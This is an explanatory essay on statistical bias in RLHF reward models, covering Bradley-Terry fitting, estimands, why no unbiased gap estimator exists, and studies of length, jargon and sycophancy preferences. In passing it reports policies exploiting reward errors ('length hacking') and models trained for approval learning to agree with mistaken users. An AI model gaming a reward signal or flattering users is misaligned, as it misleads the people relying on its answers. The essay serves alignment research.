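# What it would mean for a learned reward model to be unbiased

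## How a reward model is learned, and what statisticians mean by bias

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, with higher numbers meant for better answers. Developers of language models use such functions in training because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. They usually fit the function to the choices of people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Researchers often describe reward models as biased, for instance toward long answers or answers that flatter the user, and have published many methods for removing the bias. But an estimate is biased only relative to some true value, and there are several candidates for the value that a reward model should estimate. The choice among them determines whether a given reward model is biased, in which direction, and by how much.

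### From comparisons to a trained model

The wider procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and its three steps became the standard recipe. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into every possible pair of answers and fitted a reward model to the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model, called the policy in this role, wrote answers to a further set of prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

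That last step includes a brake. The team subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give several reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy close to a model that already works, which limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

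Data collection now takes many forms. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, shows side-by-side tests on ChatGPT's own users, public voting sites that allow ties, and an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. Almost every developer reduces the results to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers can do without human choices for mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use preferences where no such check exists.

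### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting scores out of choices takes an assumption about how the choices depend on the scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced it in 1929 with a number for each competitor's "playing strength", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. For two answers to a prompt it reads

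$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds that a person prefers one answer to another equal the first answer's reward minus the second's, a difference called the reward gap. If the gap is 0, the person is equally likely to prefer either answer. If it is 1, they prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time.

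Developers then look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. That is the same as minimizing the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, and the average runs over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

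Suppose a user's prompt contains a factual mistake, which answer A corrects and answer B agrees with. Suppose also that 70% of new users prefer B, only 20% of experienced users do, and new users make up 80% of the annotator pool. B then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of the labels. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that share, so with enough labels, B's fitted reward exceeds A's by about ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

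The labels say nothing about where the two scores lie, only how far apart they are. B at 0.41 and A at 0 fit the data exactly as well as B at 100.41 and A at 100. In general, take any reward $r$ and add a constant $c(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels from every comparison:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

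Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the choice probabilities nor the loss. Ouyang and colleagues used this fact to shift their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant doesn't affect the finished policy either. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant to the reward multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

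Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine its value without further assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, but not the overall level of the scores. For a reward model trained on comparisons alone, it is therefore meaningless to complain that an answer's score of 7.2 is too high, and any complaint about bias has to concern a gap. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that a model fitted to numerical ratings by regression, by contrast, is penalized if all its scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, because they then miss the average rating for that prompt.

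### Estimands, estimators and error

Medical statisticians have terms for this kind of problem. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, distinguishes the estimand (the target of estimation), the estimator (the method) and the estimate (the resulting number). The regulator was concerned that people misread a reported treatment effect when nobody has said precisely which effect it is. For example, if some patients stop taking the drug halfway through a trial, one estimand is the effect of prescribing the drug, whether or not patients keep taking it, and another is the effect if everyone had kept taking it. An analysis that estimates one of these correctly can be wrong about the other.

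*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article for sociologists, adds that researchers should define the target in terms that exist outside any statistical model, then state the assumptions that connect it to something observable in the data. "The reward function that minimizes the logistic loss" doesn't meet this requirement, because it only describes the estimator again. Both "the log-odds that a randomly drawn member of our annotator pool prefers B" and "the log-odds that a well-informed person prefers B" meet it, although estimating the second from the pool's labels requires much stronger assumptions.

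With a target in hand, the statistical bias of an estimator $\hat\theta$ for a true value $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta,$$

the average estimate over many imagined repetitions of the data collection, minus the truth. Variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average. In the example, ten annotators drawn from the pool might easily split eight to two for B, or four to six against, and the fitted gap would jump about accordingly. More labels cure this. The typical random error in the gap is about 0.20 with 100 labels and 0.06 with 1,000. They do not cure bias that comes from asking the wrong people or asking under the wrong conditions.

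An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. Consistency and unbiasedness are different properties, as the fitted gap shows. The share of labels that B wins in a sample is an exactly unbiased estimate of the 60%, but the gap computed from that share is not an exactly unbiased estimate of +0.41. About six times in a thousand, all ten annotators in a sample of ten will choose B, and then the best-fitting gap is infinite. Fang and colleagues note that the estimated score of anything that wins all its comparisons diverges to infinity. An average that includes infinite values is not useful for measuring bias. Penalizing large scores keeps the estimates finite but pulls them toward zero, a small bias that statisticians accept on purpose.

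For a fixed set of items, the estimates are still consistent under the standard conditions, which *ResponseRank* (2025) gives as sufficiently connected comparisons and enough data. The workable meaning of "unbiased" for a reward model is therefore that its reward gaps approach the true ones as labels accumulate. Even this is an idealization, because a given pair of answers may get very few labels. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, to save money. In practice, a reward model's gap for one pair therefore depends heavily on what the network has learned from similar pairs.

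Misspecification, a separate source of error, occurs when no reward function in the assumed model reproduces the true choice probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model can always fit a single pair of answers exactly, but it restricts how the probabilities for different pairs relate: if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up, and the model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If 60% instead prefer C to A, no three scores can produce the resulting cycle. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, however many labels are collected. Fang and colleagues explain this limitation by noting that $n$ answers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only $n-1$ free scores to account for them. The loss still has a minimum in such cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,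 Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the fit orders answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

### Prejudice and spurious features

Outside statistics, "bias" has other meanings, and machine learning papers switch between them with little warning. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) sort these meanings into a taxonomy in *Bias in Machine Learning*. In a single paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT did not improve on "bias", meaning its results on two tests of stereotyping, and that they normalized their reward model with "a bias", meaning the harmless additive constant.

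The most familiar sense of bias is social prejudice. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) separates it from statistical bias with the example of crime data, which can be an accurate record and still carry the prejudices of the society that decided what to count as a crime. Similarly, if annotators mark down answers written in a particular dialect, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly has no statistical bias relative to them but is still prejudiced. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that the statistical sense does not cover the full range of risks. Like statistical bias, societal bias can be described as a deviation from a target, but the target is an ideal. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes it as a systematic gap between the world as it is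 and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination.

In work on reward models, "bias" most commonly has a third sense, which is reliance on a spurious feature. Such a feature predicts the reward, but people think it should not affect the true quality of an answer. Raheja and Pochhi use "reward model bias" this way when they explain length hacking, in which a policy learns to write longer answers because they score higher. The difficulty is deciding which features should not matter. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022), which is about the social sciences, proposes to call something a bias when one variable has a direct causal effect on another and people consider the effect unjustified. In the case of length, an experiment can show that longer answers score higher because of their length, but whether that effect is unjustified depends on what the score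 is for. If annotators do prefer longer answers, a model that rewards length accurately reflects their preferences.

### One fitted gap, several true values

Agreement with the user's mistake could be a spurious feature of answer B or part of what people want from it. Two more invented facts show how much this distinction matters. Among people who see a fact-check before they choose, B wins only 25% of the time, a gap of ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. The product's actual users are evenly split between new and experienced, so B would win 45% of a vote among them, a gap of −0.20.

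| Reference point | Share preferring B | True gap, B minus A | Error of the fitted +0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator pool | 60% | +0.41 | none |
| People shown a fact-check | 25% | −1.10 | too high by 1.50 |
| The whole user base | 45% | −0.20 | too high by 0.61 |
| A written rule that answers must correct mistakes | not applicable | below zero; the designers set the size | too high, by an amount that depends on the rule |

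The estimator and the labels are the same in every row. A million more labels from the same pool would bring the estimated gap within a few thousandths of +0.41 but would not change the last column. The gap's sign also matters, because a policy trained on +0.41 moves toward agreeing with the mistake, while one trained on any of the other gaps moves toward correcting it. We can judge whether a debiasing method works only after choosing a row. For example, subtracting 0.61 removes all the bias relative to the user base, removes less than half of it relative to people who saw the fact-check, and introduces a bias of 0.61 relative to the annotators.

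There are four main positions on which row holds the true value. Under fidelity to annotators, the right gap is the one that reproduces the labelers' choices. Under idealized preferences, it is the gap that people would produce if they had the relevant facts and thought carefully. Under fidelity to a population, it comes from using a stated rule to combine the preferences of everyone the system is meant to serve. The fourth position is that the labels have no settled preference behind them, so the designers must choose a standard and defend it.

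## Unbiased with respect to the annotators

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons observe only the annotators' choices. To say what people would choose with better information, or what a whole user base would choose, they have to make and defend further assumptions. Developers who aim only to reproduce the annotators' choices don't need those assumptions. Their model is accurate if it matches the choices, whether or not the annotators chose well.

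### Checking a model against held-out labels

This reference point also makes errors measurable. The developer sets some comparisons aside before training and later tests the model's predictions on them. Suppose the model predicts that a share $q$ of the annotator pool prefers answer B to answer A, and the true share is $p$. Draw two annotators at random, write $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for their choices (1 for B, 0 for A), and multiply the two prediction errors. Because the annotators choose independently,

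$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-Y_1)(q-Y_2)\big] = (q-p)^2.$$

The average of this product over many held-out pairs estimates the model's mean squared error against the annotators. This works even though nobody knows $p$ for any single pair, and it doesn't require a theory of what makes an answer good.

With only one label per pair, a developer can still rank models by using a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logistic loss. The expected penalty under such a rule is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) relies on this property to train language models that grade answers, using a single label on each of 50,000 prompts. Those labels came from another language model, but the mathematics is the same for human labels.

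Calibration is a looser check. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) defines it as agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies of outcomes. When a calibrated reward model predicts 70%, the favored answer wins in 70% of those comparisons. In the paper's tests of reward models on a benchmark, rather than on annotators' labels, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy. Errors can also cancel across comparisons that receive the same prediction. If B's true share is 40% for half the pairs and 80% for the rest, a model that predicts 60% for all of them is perfectly calibrated even though all its reward gaps are wrong.

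### Why no estimator of a reward gap is unbiased

No formula gives an unbiased estimate of the true gap $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, even though the target is this concrete. We have already seen that the gap computed from the observed share of wins is biased, and a proof of a few lines shows that every other formula is too.

Collect $n$ independent comparisons of A and B. An estimator is any rule that assigns a number $T(k)$ to the outcome "B won $k$ times". Its expected value is

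$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, T(k)\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For any finite values of $T(k)$, the expected value is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. An unbiased estimator would need it to equal $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. But as $p$ approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit, while the polynomial approaches $T(n)$. Setting $T(n)$ to infinity doesn't help, because the expected value is then infinite for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

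The estimator still fails to be unbiased even if we know in advance that the gap is moderate, say between −2 and 2. The derivative of the log-odds is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. If a polynomial matched the log-odds on some interval, its derivative $Q(p)$, also a polynomial, would satisfy $p(1-p)\,Q(p) = 1$ there. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the equation would also hold at $p = 0$, where the left side is 0.

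Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* recounts the general result, which Kolmogorov proved in 1950: $n$ yes-or-no trials allow unbiased estimates of exactly the polynomials in $p$ of degree at most $n$. The squared error $(q-p)^2$ has degree two, which is why two labels per pair were enough to estimate it. *Nonestimable parametric functions for some discrete distributions* (1987) gives a version that covers whole datasets. If the data can take only finitely many values, no quantity with an unbounded range has an unbiased estimator. A fixed number of comparisons among fixed answers has only finitely many possible outcomes, so adding comparisons with other answers or using a neural network doesn't make an unbiased estimate of such a quantity possible.

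There is one way out, which is to let the number of labels depend on what the labels turn out to be. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, collects comparisons until B has won $r$ times, then starts again and collects until A has won $r$ times. If the two rounds take $N_1$ and $N_2$ comparisons, the estimate is

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N_2-1}\Big) - \Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N_1-1}\Big),$$

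and it is exactly unbiased when $r$ is at least 2. The proof above doesn't apply because $N_1$ and $N_2$ have no upper limit. On average the procedure uses $r/(p(1-p))$ labels. By Mendo's bound, keeping the typical error below 0.20 takes $r = 27$, or about 112 labels for a pair that splits 60 to 40, and more than 2,700 for one that splits 99 to 1. Developers who buy one label per pair are not going to do this.

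### The size and direction of the error

The bias matters more when nearly all annotators prefer the same response. A common way to avoid infinite estimates is to add half a win to each side before taking the log-odds. With ten labels and a true share of 60%, the adjusted estimate averages 0.407, while the true gap is 0.405. That bias is trivial next to the estimate's random error of about 0.66. With a true share of 99%, the estimate averages 2.93, while the true gap is 4.60, and the largest estimate that ten labels can produce is 3.04.

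Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the same problem for many items at once. They treat bias as a matter of fairness, since a rating system shouldn't systematically underrate certain players. The standard estimator picks the scores between $-B$ and $B$ that make the observed results most probable, where $B$ is a known bound on the size of the true scores. In one simulation, they gave 25 items true scores evenly spaced from −1 to 1, compared every pair five times, and repeated this 5,000 times. On average, the estimator underrated the best items and overrated the worst.

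The limit itself causes this. Suppose an item's true score is exactly $B$. In some runs it wins too rarely by chance, and its estimate falls below $B$. In others it wins too often, but the estimate can't rise above $B$, so the average estimate is too low.

Removing the limit makes matters worse because it brings back infinite scores for items that win or lose every comparison, which leaves the bias of the unconstrained estimator undefined. Even with those cases excluded, the estimator errs in the opposite direction and overestimates strong items on average. The log-odds curve gets steeper as $p$ nears 1, so a few extra wins raise a strong item's estimate by more than the same number of missing wins would lower it.

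Wang and colleagues' "stretched" estimator keeps a limit on the scores but makes it looser than the true one, for example 2 when the true scores stay within 1. The two errors then largely cancel. They prove that, with $d$ items and $k$ comparisons per pair, the worst bias of the standard estimator is at least of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$, while the worst bias of the stretched estimator is at most of order $1/(dk)$, up to logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many comparisons per pair would cut the first bound tenfold and the second nearly a hundredfold. Stretching the limit doesn't worsen the order of the mean squared error, which remains the best any estimator can achieve.

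Reward models seldom have an explicit limit on their scores, but developers often stop training early or penalize large weights, and both practices keep scores from becoming extreme. Like an explicit limit, they probably make the gaps between the best and worst answers too small.

### Why consistency is the more useful demand

A method can be right on average about the probability and wrong on average about the reward, even though each determines the other, because the average of the log-odds generally differs from the log-odds of the average. Suppose the true share is 90%, and an estimator returns 81% half the time and 99% the other half. It is unbiased for the share, but the corresponding reward gaps are 1.45 and 4.60, which average 3.02, while the true gap is 2.20.

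Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, use a slot machine to illustrate a closely related problem. After 100 straight losses, a gambler can tell that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to keep playing, but it matters a great deal for estimating the logarithm of the chance.

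Strict unbiasedness therefore depends on the scale we use to report the answer, and an estimator that was unbiased for the gap would generally be biased for the probability. Consistency holds on both scales. If the estimated share approaches 60% as labels accumulate, the estimated gap must approach 0.41, because the log-odds change smoothly with the share.

Consistency isn't automatic, though. Wang and colleagues contrast their setting with Sur and Candès's work on high-dimensional logistic regression, in which the unconstrained estimator exaggerates large coefficients and is inconsistent. A reward model has billions of parameters and perhaps tens of thousands of labels, so we should test whether it comes close to its annotators.

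### How trained reward models depart from people's choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such a test on five features of answers: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so the team built counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites cancels side effects of rewriting itself. The team made pairs for 100 questions per feature, had three people judge each pair, and scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

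They report two measures. Write $\Delta s_i$ for the score of the answer with more of the feature minus the score of the other, and $h_i$ for the human majority's choice, with 1 meaning the answer with more of the feature. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac1N\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model scores the altered answer higher, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority. Only miscalibration compares the model with people pair by pair. The models scored the list-formatted answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, the most striking skew the team reports. But people preferred the lists about as often, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. By the annotators' standard, then, a strong preference for lists is hardly a bias. For vagueness and jargon,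 the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%.

The correlations also show that the models rewarded these features, while people mildly disliked them on average. Across the altered pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice. The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer used list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model can learn this pattern and apply it where people would not.

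The 39.4% is hard to read as a measure of statistical bias for two reasons. First, the majority of three judges is a noisy estimate of what most of the pool prefers. If the pool splits 60 to 40, three random members will side with the minority view about 35% of the time, so even a model that always picks the pool's favorite would score 35% "miscalibration" on such pairs. (The measure is also not calibration in Thies and colleagues' sense, because it ignores the predicted probabilities.) Second, the judges for four of the five features were online workers in the United States and Britain, not the people behind the Skywork labels, so some of the disagreement may be between these two groups. Neither reason explains why the models' errors lean so consistently toward vagueness and jargon.

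To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data. For pairs in which neither answer had the feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, then added a comparison in which the originally chosen answer beats the rewritten one. After further training on a mix of these comparisons and ordinary ones, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

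The averages combine decreases and increases in miscalibration. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the repair, the models favored lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The added comparisons were based on the researchers' rule that the answer with the feature should lose, not on annotators' judgments. Where people like the feature, training on these comparisons moves the model away from their preferences.

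### Values inherited from the base model

Departures also have sources other than the training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or fragment of a word) to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scores varied widely between models. Most models gave higher scores to common words, and this tendency weakened but did not vanish after controlling for how positive the words were. Several also gave very low scores to names of minority groups, possibly because such words often appear in the rejected answers of safety training data.

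The human baseline came from a website where over 12,000 volunteers had compared things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation between models and volunteers was 0.29, so they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. "Black people" ranked around 200th of some 7,500 items among the volunteers and around 6,600th on average among the models. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a somewhat different question. They were also not the models' annotators, so the correlation is reason for concern but doesn't measure bias relative to the labels.

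A later experiment gets around the missing baseline by comparing two reward models with each other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement ("agency") higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships ("communion") higher, which suggests that the labels alone did not determine the rewards. The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any reward training. During training on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the difference between the reward models narrowed, then leveled off about a third of the way through.

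More data helped. In the 2026 experiments, Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. One would hope for this from a consistent estimator, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after as many comparisons. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a training method that deliberately preserves features of the base model.

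This is probably because few of the comparisons are relevant to one-word questions about the greatest thing ever, so the network relies on what it learned in pretraining. Two models that give different gaps for the same pair cannot both match the same annotators, so at least one is biased even by this modest standard. The experiment can't show which, because nobody asked the annotators these questions.

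### The objection that annotators make mistakes

The main objection to this position is that a model with none of these departures would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes. In the running example, 60% of the pool preferred the answer that agreed with the user's factual error, so a faithful model rewards that answer. Testing on held-out labels can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same pool and contain the same preference.

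Defenders of fidelity to the annotators can accept the considerable evidence that annotators err and still ask what makes a particular choice a mistake. One reply is that answer A was better because it was accurate, which judges the labels by accuracy. Another is that they would have switched after a fact-check, which judges the labels by what the annotators would choose if better informed. Either may be the right standard, but both come from outside the labels.

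*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies such a standard. It defines bias by correctness and tests five reward models on questions with known answers. On school mathematics problems, for instance, an unbiased model should pick a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized them. Adding an expression of doubt to the start of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

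That test does not involve the annotators. If they dislike hedged answers, even correct ones, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will fail it. Training the model to pass would make it worse at predicting those choices, and the developer would need a reason from outside the labels to value correctness over what the annotators chose.

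## Unbiased with respect to what people would prefer if better informed

A developer who wants to overrule the annotators' choices can argue that the annotators themselves would have chosen differently if they had known more. On this view, a label is evidence of an idealized preference, the one a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A reward model that reproduces uninformed choices is then biased, however well it predicts held-out labels.

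### Full-information accounts

Philosophers and economists developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but drinking it would be bad for them. A 2012 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author uses this example and traces the usual remedy to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered what a person would want if they accurately foresaw the consequences.

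In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true preferences" as those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt had proposed something similar in 1979. According to Gwern's summary in *Against utilitarianism*, Brandt's utilitarianism measures utility by how far the desires of one's fully informed self are satisfied.

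Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a step by asking what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showtimes, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. Reward models need this step too, because an annotator who already knows the answer to a question may find any explanation tedious. The sensible target is the response that this annotator would want someone who doesn't know the answer to receive.

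*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed idealized preferences as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

The full proposal asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. A person who thought faster might, for example, see and prefer a simpler plan that would otherwise take another week's thought to find. Someone who was more the person they wished to be would lack the desires they now disown. If Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition doesn't include the killing. The AI would act where humanity's extrapolated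 wishes agree strongly enough.

Yudkowsky also names three quantities for judging an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He advises people who want to help a friend to extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, at least between humans.

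### Labels as measurements with error

In statistical terms, this is a problem of measurement error. Let $p^*$ be the share of the annotator pool that would prefer answer B under the ideal conditions, and $p$ the share that prefers it now. A label $Y$, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, then has three parts:

$$Y = \underbrace{p^*}_{\text{idealized preference}} + \underbrace{(p - p^*)}_{\text{systematic error}} + \underbrace{(Y - p)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

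In the running example, B agrees with the user's factual mistake and A corrects it. B gets 60% of the pool's labels, but only 25% among people who see a fact-check. If we take the fact-check as the ideal condition, each label is the sum of the informed preference rate (0.25), the bias (0.35) and noise. A vote for B is 1 = 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40, and a vote for A is 0 = 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.60. Averaging over many labels removes the noise but leaves the bias. If the people who saw the fact-check are otherwise like the rest of the pool, at least 35 of every 60 votes for B came from people who would have switched to A after seeing it.

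"Unbiased" now means that the estimated reward gap approaches the idealized gap of −1.10 as the developer collects more labels. Fitting the raw labels makes it approach +0.41 instead.

Testing on held-out labels would penalize a model for correctly predicting what people would prefer if better informed. On the squared-error measure that uses two labels per pair, a model that predicted the idealized 25% would have an error of (0.25 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.12, while a model that predicted 60% would have an error of zero.

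If annotators overrate both answers by the same amount, the error cancels from the comparison, but careless choices still distort it. Suppose the annotators are fully informed but pick at random 20% of the time. B's share rises from 25% to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, and the reward gap shrinks from −1.10 to −0.85. Random picks pull every gap toward zero but can't reverse one. Annotators' errors can change which answer has the higher reward only if they favor one answer overall.

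### Evidence that the errors lean in one direction

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to expect that they do. People share many of their misconceptions. For example, the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates the proportion of the world's children who are vaccinated. An annotator who believes this may mark down a correct answer, and so may most of the colleagues who could have outvoted them. Kazeev and Phan also argue that raters judge by fluency, confidence and length on topics outside their expertise. They cite work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, in which models trained for approval learn to agree with users who need correcting.

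The tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues offer some support. Their human judges chose sycophantic answers more often than the reward models did, so at least in that comparison the models did not add the preference for flattery. But on the present view, liking an agreeable answer is an error only if the judges would stop liking it once they were better informed, and the tests did not cover that.

An experiment that changes only what annotators believe comes closer to showing what they would prefer if better informed. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied annotators' beliefs about how capable the AI is. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is the better choice only if the car drives extremely well. An annotator who wrongly assumes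 it does will prefer clips of the cliff road, and training on those labels may lead the car to drive off the cliff.

Their preference model has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but with a different score. The probability that an annotator prefers clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\big), \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t).$$

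Here $\pi_b$ is the policy the annotator imagines the car will follow. The advantage $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much more future reward the car gets by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ than by behaving as it usually would under $\pi_b$, if it follows $\pi_b$ afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the annotator picks the higher-scoring clip.

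Two annotators with the same values can give opposite labels if they disagree about how the agent will act later. Suppose a safe action brings a reward of 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between a move worth +10 and a move worth −10. If the agent picks the good move with probability $w$, the risky action is worth $20w - 10$, ignoring the discount. An annotator who believes $w$ is 0.9 values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If $w$ is really 0.4, the risky action is worth −2, and an annotator who knew this would prefer the safe one.

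Dandekar and colleagues also bound how much a mistaken belief can cost. Suppose the annotator's belief misjudges the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, compared with the ideal belief. Then

$$J_{\text{mistaken}} \ge J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of the policy that results from training. The proof assumes comparisons of single actions, labels without noise, and a policy that obeys every label. Under those assumptions, the mistake can change what the policy does only in the one affected situation. It also changes the choice there only if the action it favors is at most $\delta$ worse than the best one. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ allows for the situation coming up at every step. If it comes up only once, at the start, the loss is at most $\delta$.

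For several mistakes, the paper gives the same bound, using the largest $\delta$. This bound needs a further condition, because an annotator may underrate the best action in a situation by $\delta$ and overrate another action by $\delta$. The loss each time that situation occurs can then approach $2\delta$.

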